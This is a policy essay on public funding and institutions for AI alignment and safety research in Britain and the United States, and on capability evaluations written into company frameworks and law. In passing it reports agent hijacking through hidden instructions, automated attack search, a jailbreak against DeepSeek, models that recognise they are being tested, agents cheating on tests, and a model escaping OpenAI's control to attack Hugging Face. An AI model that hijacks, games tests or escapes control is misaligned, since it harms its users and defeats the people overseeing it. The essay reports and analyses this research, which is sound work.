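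It is hard to tell how much research the fund made possible that would not have happened otherwise. One way to find out could be to check whether the teams behind the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted proposals did the same research with other money. If most of them did, the 60 winners might have managed without the institute too. The 41 proposals had passed a first assessment of their relevance, feasibility and originality, but not a full review. The average grant was at most £450,000, so paying for all 41 at that rate would have cost about £18 million more.

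In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute gave researchers six weeks over the summer to apply and allowed one week to assess all the first-stage applications. A six-week deadline favours people who already have a suitable project or can quickly adapt one. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a member of the institute's staff.

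The institute particularly wanted people from outside the field. The UK government's call, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute explains that it also chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It sorted its list of problems by academic discipline, so an economist could go straight to questions about incentives.

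Rewriting the call in the language of several disciplines was a sensible way to attract newcomers. It costs almost nothing and brings the call closer to their past work, whereas Myers found that moving scientists with money alone is expensive. Advice from staff may also reduce the pivot penalty by filling gaps in what newcomers know.

### Who received the money

Six of the awards give an idea of the range. The last column is a rough judgement based on the researchers' earlier work.

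| Project | Main field of the lead researchers | Already in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Machine learning | Yes |
| Models' awareness of being tested | Machine learning and its security | Yes |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Operations research and reinforcement learning | Partly |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Statistics | Partly |
| Incentives and information for controlling AI | Economics | No |
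| More predictable training | Physics and neuroscience | Mostly not |

The first project belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the checker is trained to have as few goals of its own as possible. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, an overlap that is hard to avoid in so small a field. The advisers guide the fund's general direction, while reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals.

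The project on tests is closest to the institute's own needs. It concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which makes the test results less informative. The grant pays five researchers in Germany to work on it full-time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026).

Two awards went to overlapping groups at Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's plan for a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Statistician John Duchi leads the other group, which includes Van Roy and is studying what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

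The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are the clearest newcomers. They usually study mechanism design, or how to write rules so that people who know more than you do, and want something different, still behave well. A misaligned AI system poses a similar problem, except that engineers can decide what the system remembers, which no employer can do with an employee. In 2026 Bergemann and Morris, with Andrew Koh, released a working paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which attracted wide attention on social media, according to Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*. The paper's title is almost the same as their project's, so the grant may well have paid for some of the work.

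The project on training shows how hard it can be to tell new alignment research from older work with a new purpose. Optimisers are the procedures that adjust a neural network during training, and it is difficult to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Eva Silverstein of Stanford had already helped to develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test it on larger models and examine whether it can steer training towards better-aligned results, which is plainly alignment research. They will also examine whether a related change makes training faster and models better, which would interest any AI company, whatever its views on safety.

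In these six cases, the fund reached well beyond established safety groups but did not exclude them. Universities and funders tend to publicise their most striking projects, so the other 54 may be more conventional.

### A second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. By August the AI Security Institute had replaced that promise with a notice, in *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

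The institute gave no reason in the notice. A shortage of people is the more likely explanation, because the alignment team had run the first round and several of its members, including Irving, were leaving. Lack of political interest is a poor explanation, because ministers had praised the fund six months before the notice and increased the institute's budget two months after it.

An interruption like this matters most for the researchers the institute worked hardest to attract, because they may return to their old subjects when the money ends, as many NIH grantees did. The ELLIS grant lasts two years. An economist or physicist whose grant runs out in 2028 will need another funder that understands both alignment and their own field, and the Alignment Project was one of very few.

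### Resolution

The people who left the institute joined with Timaeus, a small non-profit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. Together they founded a research organisation in Berkeley, California, first called Sequent and now Resolution. The founders include Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute, and four people from Timaeus. They want to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

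Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional. The remaining $108 million is about three times the total that the Alignment Project spread across 60 teams.

Irving gave family reasons for leaving London and returning to the San Francisco area. In the farewell essay, Irving called the institute "my favourite job to date" and urged senior researchers to apply there. Nothing in the essay suggests that the government had discouraged alignment research or that the institute's new name had made the research harder.

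The founders explain the organisation itself by the state of the field. They think superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, and that the methods AI companies use cannot give much confidence in advance that it will be safe. They want theory to supply more of that confidence. One aim is to prove what they call asymptotic guarantees. Roughly, such a proof would show that

P(unsafe behaviour after n steps of training) ≤ ε for every n above some number N,

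where ε is a risk that people are willing to accept. Mathematicians have proved results like this for some simpler learning methods, but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions, and then to change how companies train models so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

Boyer and Moore's objection to design proof also applies here, because the real system may not match the simplified one. Resolution's founders accept this. They call their proofs "toy" ones that experiments should always supplement, and say any of their research directions could fail. They are relying on having several, which cover ways for models to supervise one another, learning theory, game theory, the "personas" that models adopt, and agent foundations, the subject that lost the most ground as the field grew.

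Irving disagrees with the companies mainly about how much present evidence shows about more capable models. Irving recalls discussing this with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving thinks that too much may change once models exceed human ability, since all existing data comes from below that level. Irving gives the example of a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but readily produced racist poems after its developers trained it to write poetry too. More capable models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the example is only weak evidence about today's systems. But Amodei's side has no direct evidence about superintelligence either, which is why Irving wants theory.

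The founders' case for a separate organisation, rather than housing the research in a university, a company or the institute itself, is partly practical. They expect AI to do much of the work, which requires a lot of computing, and they think companies will share their best models only with groups that have strong security. A large organisation can pay for computing and security more easily than several small ones. The founders also want researchers from different areas in the same building, because groups that exchange ideas every six months would have few chances to do so before superintelligence arrived.

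They decided against joining an AI company because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment. They also think that company safety teams have settled on too few approaches, and that if they joined one, they too would be drawn into urgent work on current models. A government institute, which is also independent of companies, could have addressed most of these concerns, but it would have struggled to match the money and to offer a large office in Berkeley.

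Resolution adds less to the field than its budget suggests, at least at first, because its founders already worked on alignment and have only changed employers. They acknowledge that experienced people are scarce, that their recruiting may worsen the shortage for others, and that they don't plan to train beginners. Philanthropy has strengthened a team that the government assembled, while the government's own Alignment Project, which was designed to bring new people into the field, is paused.

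### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's second public programme in this area is larger and more theoretical. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, began Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, but Safeguarded AI started from a particular technical idea.

The idea was to make an AI system prove that its actions were safe. Experts would first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen there. An AI system would then design a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller would stay within those limits with some stated probability. A simpler program would check the proof and block any controller whose proof failed. People would not have to trust or understand the AI system,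 as long as they trusted the model of the grid and the checker.

The plan originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists only tools and applications. General-purpose models had meanwhile become very good at writing code and proofs, which left less reason to pay for a specialised system.

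The stated aim has also changed. At first it was to use proof to protect people from an AI system. ARIA now also wants to show that "fleets of AI agents" can model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control. In September 2026 it was accepting applications for work on cybersecurity. The Orange Book deliberately did not require the slow work of verifying real programs. If AI agents can do that work, ARIA may achieve a level of verification that the Pentagon could not.

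ARIA's change of direction, like the institute's change of name, was a move towards security, but it also changed which projects could get money. At least 11 of ARIA's theory projects were still active in September 2026 and at least seven had closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's research on a mathematical theory of safe learning, one of the projects closest to traditional alignment. Closed projects may simply have reached their planned end, so the closures do not show that ARIA cut theory to pay for cybersecurity. Political interest in cyberattacks probably made the new aim easier to defend, but the progress of AI models would have forced ARIA to reconsider the old plan anyway.

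### Renewed attention in late 2026

Political attention to AI rose sharply again in autumn 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million (about $161 million) in October, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. The government presented the wider package as a response to cyber, biological and other threats, and it included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological dangers.

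At the end of November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was more about loss of control than crime or weapons. The directors believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

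This is close to the argument that Resolution's founders make for their research. Burnham took up the concern and made human control of AI a priority for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. However, most of the institute's new tasks are ones that suit a government. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions international standards, independent evaluation of companies' models and help for other countries, but not grants for alignment research.

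Even the testing depends on the companies' cooperation, because the institute has no legal power to make them share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute lost its early access for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the institute should therefore rely less on testing models before release. They suggest supporting British firms that evaluate AI, and working with ARIA on neglected problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. But they advise against making the institute a research funder, because that could easily overstretch its technical staff, who are its most important asset.

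That is a reasonable worry about a body that has just lost much of one team. But following the advice would hurt academics outside the usual safety groups, whom companies have little reason to pay and Resolution does not plan to train. Running another round would take some staff time, but the first one drew more than 800 applications in six weeks, and the institute now has considerably more money than it did then.

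## The American AI institute under two administrations

The British institute kept most of its research when ministers renamed it. The American institute was in a more difficult position because Donald Trump had campaigned in 2024 on repealing the executive order that led to its creation.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, to write guidelines for developing AI safely and to work out how to test models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The department then set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. No law established it, so a later president could redirect or close it without asking Congress.

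In May 2024 the institute published its aims, which were to advance the science of AI safety, turn the results into practices for developers and encourage other organisations to adopt them. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety. The institute's early work included testing models before release and writing guidelines against misuse. A consortium of companies, universities and non-profits helped with the guidelines, and by December 2024 it had more than 280 members, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

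The American institute had far less money than the British one, which began with £100 million. FedScoop reports that the American institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The amount did not change with the administration. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 researchers and leaves nothing for computers.

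### New instructions in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. The institute remained, but its instructions changed in stages. In March NIST sent the consortium's members a new research agreement that dropped "AI safety" and similar terms. According to press reports that month, it also left out earlier language encouraging research on discrimination by models based on race, gender, age or wealth, and on tools for tracing where digital content came from. NIST instead asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" and to help expand America's position in AI.

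In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks, reprinted by SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy. The centre got a third name in autumn 2026, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The table compares that list with the first institute's work, and also draws on NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, an invitation to researchers from December 2025.

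| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The main aim | The word does not appear; the centre tests for "demonstrable risks" |
| Fairness | Consortium members worked on discrimination | The centre measures "foreign political bias" |
| Security | Guidelines and tests for cyber and biological misuse | The main subject, including attacks on AI agents |
| Foreign models | No published tests | Tests of their abilities, weaknesses and possible hidden behaviour |
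| International work | A network of safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and seeking American dominance of standards |

The phrase "demonstrable risks" probably matters more to researchers than the missing word "safety". The centre's examples are cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, which experts can already test for. Research on how a much more capable model might escape human control is harder to classify as work on a demonstrable risk, at least until a model does something similar.

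### What the centre published

The centre's publications changed less than its instructions did. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the institute reported experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent working for someone else reads them and carries them out. CAISI continued this research. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) describes how the centre built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of invented files to test agents in realistic surroundings.

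The institute also built a system that searches for attacks automatically by trying many, keeping the most successful, and repeating the process with variations of them. The number of attempts it needs measures how hard a model is to hijack. A fixed list of attacks often makes a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker changes tactics after failing.

The slides credit CAISI with the January 2025 experiments, although the centre did not get that name until June. They also credit it with a taskforce on AI and national security that the first institute had set up in November 2024. Both claims are good evidence of continuity, because an organisation that wanted to break with its predecessor would be unlikely to claim its predecessor's work.

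The next table sorts some of the items in NIST's list of the centre's news, up to September 2026, by kind of work.

| Kind of work | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| American models | A joint test with Britain before release | More tests, including of unreleased models |
| Chinese models | None published | DeepSeek and Z.ai models |
| Guidelines | Two drafts on managing misuse | Automated evaluations, statistics and monitoring after release |
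| Agents | Hijacking | Hijacking, security guidelines and cheating in tests |
| International work | First meeting of the network | Shared practices for measuring AI |

CAISI's work on cheating is the clearest case of alignment research under another name. It examined how agents try to raise their scores on standard tests without doing the task as its designers intended. NIST's slides list this research under "Securing AI Agent Systems". The international network of AI safety institutes has also been renamed, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

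Some work on fake images and recordings also survived, in another part of NIST. The consortium's new agreement no longer included developing ways to label AI-generated content, but the agency was planning a benchmark to help forensic examiners recognise deepfakes reliably enough for use in court. Less of the work on social bias survived. The centre now measures whether models repeat a foreign government's political views, which is a different question from whether they are racially biased, though it requires some of the same methods.

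Tests of Chinese models are the largest addition. CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. This safety test would have suited the first institute. For the same report, CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims, a task that came from the Trump administration's priorities.

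CAISI tests American models often, but those tests receive much less publicity. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by June 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, renegotiated earlier agreements, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under such agreements, according to NIST's slides, the centre gets access to models before and after release, and companies waive their terms of service so that its staff can attack the safeguards. In return, the centre shares the results with the companies confidentially.

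Political bias may be why the centre publishes more about Chinese models than American ones, but the way it gets access to them could produce the same imbalance. Anyone can download the Chinese models and report on them, whereas an American company might stop volunteering unreleased models if the government published their faults. Either way, outside researchers can't check most of the results or build on them.

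### The case for the change and the case against

When Lutnick renamed the institute, he said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Kraus (2025) writes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the administration more broadly believed regulation would slow American companies, help China and give foreign governments a way to fine American firms. Many Republicans also thought that "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship.

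Kraus concedes that the term sometimes covers misinformation, diversity and climate change. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove all three from its widely used AI risk management framework. Eight months later, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. But Kraus warns that a government that dislikes part of a subject may come to distrust all of it. If governments wait for a crisis before they cooperate, they will have to act quickly without the institutions or trust they need.

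Kraus also finds that the turn away from safety began before Trump's return. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed European rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as the French developer Mistral. Commercial interests therefore helped to change the politics, but the timing and wording of CAISI's instructions leave little doubt that the new administration was the immediate cause of the shift in Washington.

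Other critics worried more about the centre's size. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government currently lacks the capacity to respond to the most extreme threats, and proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own secure computing facilities. The publication record supports this complaint better than the complaint about names, because most of the technical work continued after June 2025 but there was never much of it.

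In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

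A statute would make the centre harder for a later president to close, but it might not secure its funding. Congress never appropriated the full sums it had authorised in the 2002 cybersecurity Act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the 2026 spending deal gives NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement and lets "up to" $10 million of it go through CAISI, so the centre could receive less.

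### Grants to universities

CAISI tests models and writes guidelines, but it is not a major source of grants. Academic researchers depend more on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. The programme had $20 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. The first applications were due in May 2023, so the NSF must have planned the programme before most of that spring's alarm about AI, which makes philanthropy a better explanation for its origin than political attention.

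Through the programme, the NSF asked for evidence that a whole system would stay safe, including in conditions its designers had not foreseen. It also welcomed ways of inspecting a trained model for faults that ordinary testing would miss. In autumn 2023 it announced $10.9 million for the first round. Many projects concerned robots, vehicles and other machines that learn to control their movements, though some dealt with the safety of generative AI. The programme's idea of safety was broader than that of most alignment researchers, so engineers who had long worked on reliable control systems could apply without changing subject.

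Applications for a second round closed in January 2024, and there seems to have been no third. The original call had only two deadlines, so the new administration did not necessarily end the programme, but neither administration replaced it with anything similar.

The Action Plan could have led to a replacement. It recommended that DARPA start a programme with CAISI and the NSF on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, and that the next national plan for AI research prioritise these subjects. An alignment researcher could have written much of this, and it appeared four months after NIST removed "AI safety" from the consortium agreement. The administration evidently objected more to the name, and to some social questions associated with it, than to the technical problems.

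The plan had no budget of its own, however, and NIST's later documents mostly cover other parts of it. CAISI received seventeen tasks, including security research, national security tests and voluntary standards. Neither the invitation to researchers nor the March 2026 slides list interpretability as a project. This is only weak evidence that no interpretability work happened, because DARPA was to lead it.

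Congress gave $30 million in 2026 to a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lets academics use computing power and data that they could not afford themselves. The House science committee has voted 29–0 to make the resource permanent. Obernolte argued that without it, advanced research might happen only behind closed doors at companies. The resource could help academic alignment research more than anything CAISI does, but it serves every kind of AI research, and nobody has reserved a share of it for safety.

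The administration's 2027 budget request, however, would cut the science agencies by $10.4 billion, or 31 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Congress rejected similar cuts for 2026 and may reject these too. In July 2026 the government also promised $5 billion for using AI to do scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Researchers studying whether AI is safe would still have to compete for what remains of the ordinary grants.

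### Attention returns in 2026

Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank, writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that political interest in AI safety has "waxed and waned dramatically". Whittlestone suggests that researchers prepare proposals for when an incident revives that interest, and meanwhile look for work that serves both safety and other political goals. Testing models for national security serves both, which helps to explain why CAISI kept doing it.

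The revival began with cybersecurity. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on models with advanced hacking abilities. It requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments to create a classified test of those abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence, although some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that licenses medicines (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

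NIST has only a consulting role in designing these tests. The NSA had also competed with NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, for control of the Orange Book evaluations, and won in 1980. Secrecy is easier to defend this time, since a published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to try. But it also prevents academics from checking whether the test measures the danger well. The NSA's threshold now determines which models get this attention.

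The order instructs the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money for developers of AI that finds software flaws. It creates no research fund, so any such grants will displace other research.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte told a hearing that week that the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". Loss of control had become a demonstrable risk, so the centre could work on it within its instructions.

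In October, the institute joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing guidance on incidents during the training and testing of models. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The Action Plan had already led NIST to hold a workshop on AI incidents in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. More than 400 people took part. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists what still needs work, including how to collect evidence after an incident and how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and its users.

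These technical questions are new for a government standards body, and political attention helped put them on its agenda. Technical progress mattered at least as much, because there would have been little to investigate if agents had remained too weak to break into anything.

The relabelling went furthest on 29 September, when Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The next day NIST changed a web page it had first published in 2017, which is now headed *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). The NSF also renamed its AI page. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Some experts consider the term "more aspirational than accurate", according to Terrill (2026)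 in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

In alignment research, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, but federal documents now apply almost the same word to an ordinary image classifier. Word counts of grant announcements will therefore suggest a huge rise in American research on superintelligence in late 2026. In November, for instance, CAISI published a draft guide to measuring "SI-driven uplift", or how much better people perform with AI's help (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). It had listed uplift studies among its projects eleven months earlier, with "AI" in the name.

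Members of Congress introduced bills to ban superintelligence in the older sense, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Any limit that came out of such talks would be technically difficult to verify. If both countries promised not to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing, each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own models. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need records of what the chips had done that the owner could not forge and that exposed no secrets.

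Researchers were already proposing ways to check whether another country is keeping its promises about AI before 2026, but the dialogue gives governments a better reason to fund that work. The centre's task list does not include such checks, although two of its tasks concern the abilities and weaknesses of adversaries' AI systems. Other agencies may be better suited to the work, especially the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have long experience of verifying nuclear agreements, and some of their research could be secret. The centre's instructions to resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards would make it an awkward partner in designing checks that China also had to trust.

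## How tests for dangerous capabilities entered company promises and law

The British and American institutes spend much of their time on capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something dangerous. A few small groups began running these tests on language models in 2022. Four years later, leading companies base their safety promises on them, a European Union code of practice relies on them, and three American states have passed laws that encourage them.

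### How a capability evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a threat, a specific way a model could cause serious harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. For that threat, experts work out where amateurs usually get stuck, then write tasks that test whether the model could help someone past those points. If they misjudge what holds amateurs back, the model's score will be a poor measure of the danger.

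The testers then have to draw out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it had a poor prompt, too little time or no search engine. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some remedies from the EU's code, including more computing time, extra tools, better prompts and further training. Repeated attempts matter too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

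1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that completes a task 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of doing so at least once in five tries. The higher figure is the relevant one for a criminal who can recognise a good answer.

Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold that it chose beforehand. To conclude that a model needs no extra protection, it has to show that

S + m < T,

where S is the score, T is the threshold and m is an allowance for ability that the testers failed to draw out. If it can't show this, it has to add a safeguard or hold the model back. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate m. A company that ignores it is treating a failed search as proof that there was nothing to find, which is the mistake Roger Schell saw in failed attempts to break into military computers.

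METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 for dangerous capabilities before its release. One threat was that a model could do AI research on its own, which might speed up progress so much that people could not check whether the results were safe. METR gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of which involved research, and a separate open-ended research task. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on the open-ended task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

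METR could not base this conclusion on the score alone. It had picked a small set of tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to establish that limit. METR therefore also relied on the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

Five months later, METR had much better access to the company's evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both judgements can be right, since an early warning should come well before full automation.

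The case of biological weapons shows more clearly how a threshold leads to a safeguard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out from its tests that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had not established that the model could. The company therefore added filters that block dangerous answers about these weapons and tightened its security against theft of the model.

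### From GPT-4 to the Seoul commitments

The early tests did not commit companies to act on the results. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group that became METR checked whether the model could obtain money and computing power and copy itself to other machines. It could not do so effectively, but the testers had only early versions and did not train them further for the task. OpenAI had published no rule about what it would do if GPT-4 succeeded.

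In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a set of rules for which safeguards a company's own models require, depending on their test results or capabilities. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Governments turned this practice into an international promise in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies, including Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how it chose them and assess whether its models had breached them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

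The commitments do not specify a test. A company may base its thresholds on what a model can do, on estimates of risk, on the safeguards in place or on the setting in which people use the model, as long as somebody can tell whether the model has crossed them. A threshold based on risk might limit how much a model adds to the yearly damage from cybercrime. Risk is closer to what people care about than a test score, but much harder to measure, which helps explain why companies have based their thresholds mainly on capabilities.

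The promise was voluntary, and there was already reason to doubt such promises. Four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release, but six months later three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The UK government announced that 27 countries had also agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but companies have continued to set their own.

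Every safety framework contains thresholds, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. These thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind describes in words how much help or independent action from a model would count as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, although the Seoul commitments call for such an explanation. Outside experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about much of what a company should do after a threshold is breached, but they widely agreed that the amount of computing used in training should not by itself decide whether a model is too risky.

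### What the European code and the state laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing the code is optional, and a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

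The chapter on safety, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, goes well beyond the Seoul commitments. A signatory has to do the following:

- divide each major risk into tiers and describe the safeguards that each tier would require;
- estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- run lighter tests during development and a full assessment before putting a model on the market;
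- review its framework at least once a year, and send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of confirming it.

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies judge similarity partly by scores on standard tests, so a flaw in those tests could exempt a model from the independent evaluation that might have revealed the flaw.

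The European code calls for evaluations that match "at least the state of the art" but does not prescribe a method, and it allows other approaches that work as well or better. Appendix K, by contrast, kept American nuclear engineers using a 1962 equation for decades. Under the code, though, a developer and a regulator can disagree about what the state of the art is. Neither the European code nor California's law sets a numerical confidence level that a company must reach, like the 95 percent that the American reactor regulator accepted.

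California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill from the same sponsor the year before. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, publish a report before releasing a new model, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. In the framework, a large developer must describe its thresholds and how it assesses whether a model has crossed them, but it can choose which tests to use.

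A testing method could still enter Californian law without legislators voting on it. According to CalMatters, developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body adopts a particular test, every large developer will have to explain how it deals with that standard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

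| Rule | Legal force | Main demand | Does it name a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Thresholds and a published framework | No |
| EU code, 2025 | Optional way to comply with a binding law | Risk tiers, assessment before release, outside evaluators | No, but methods must match the state of the art |
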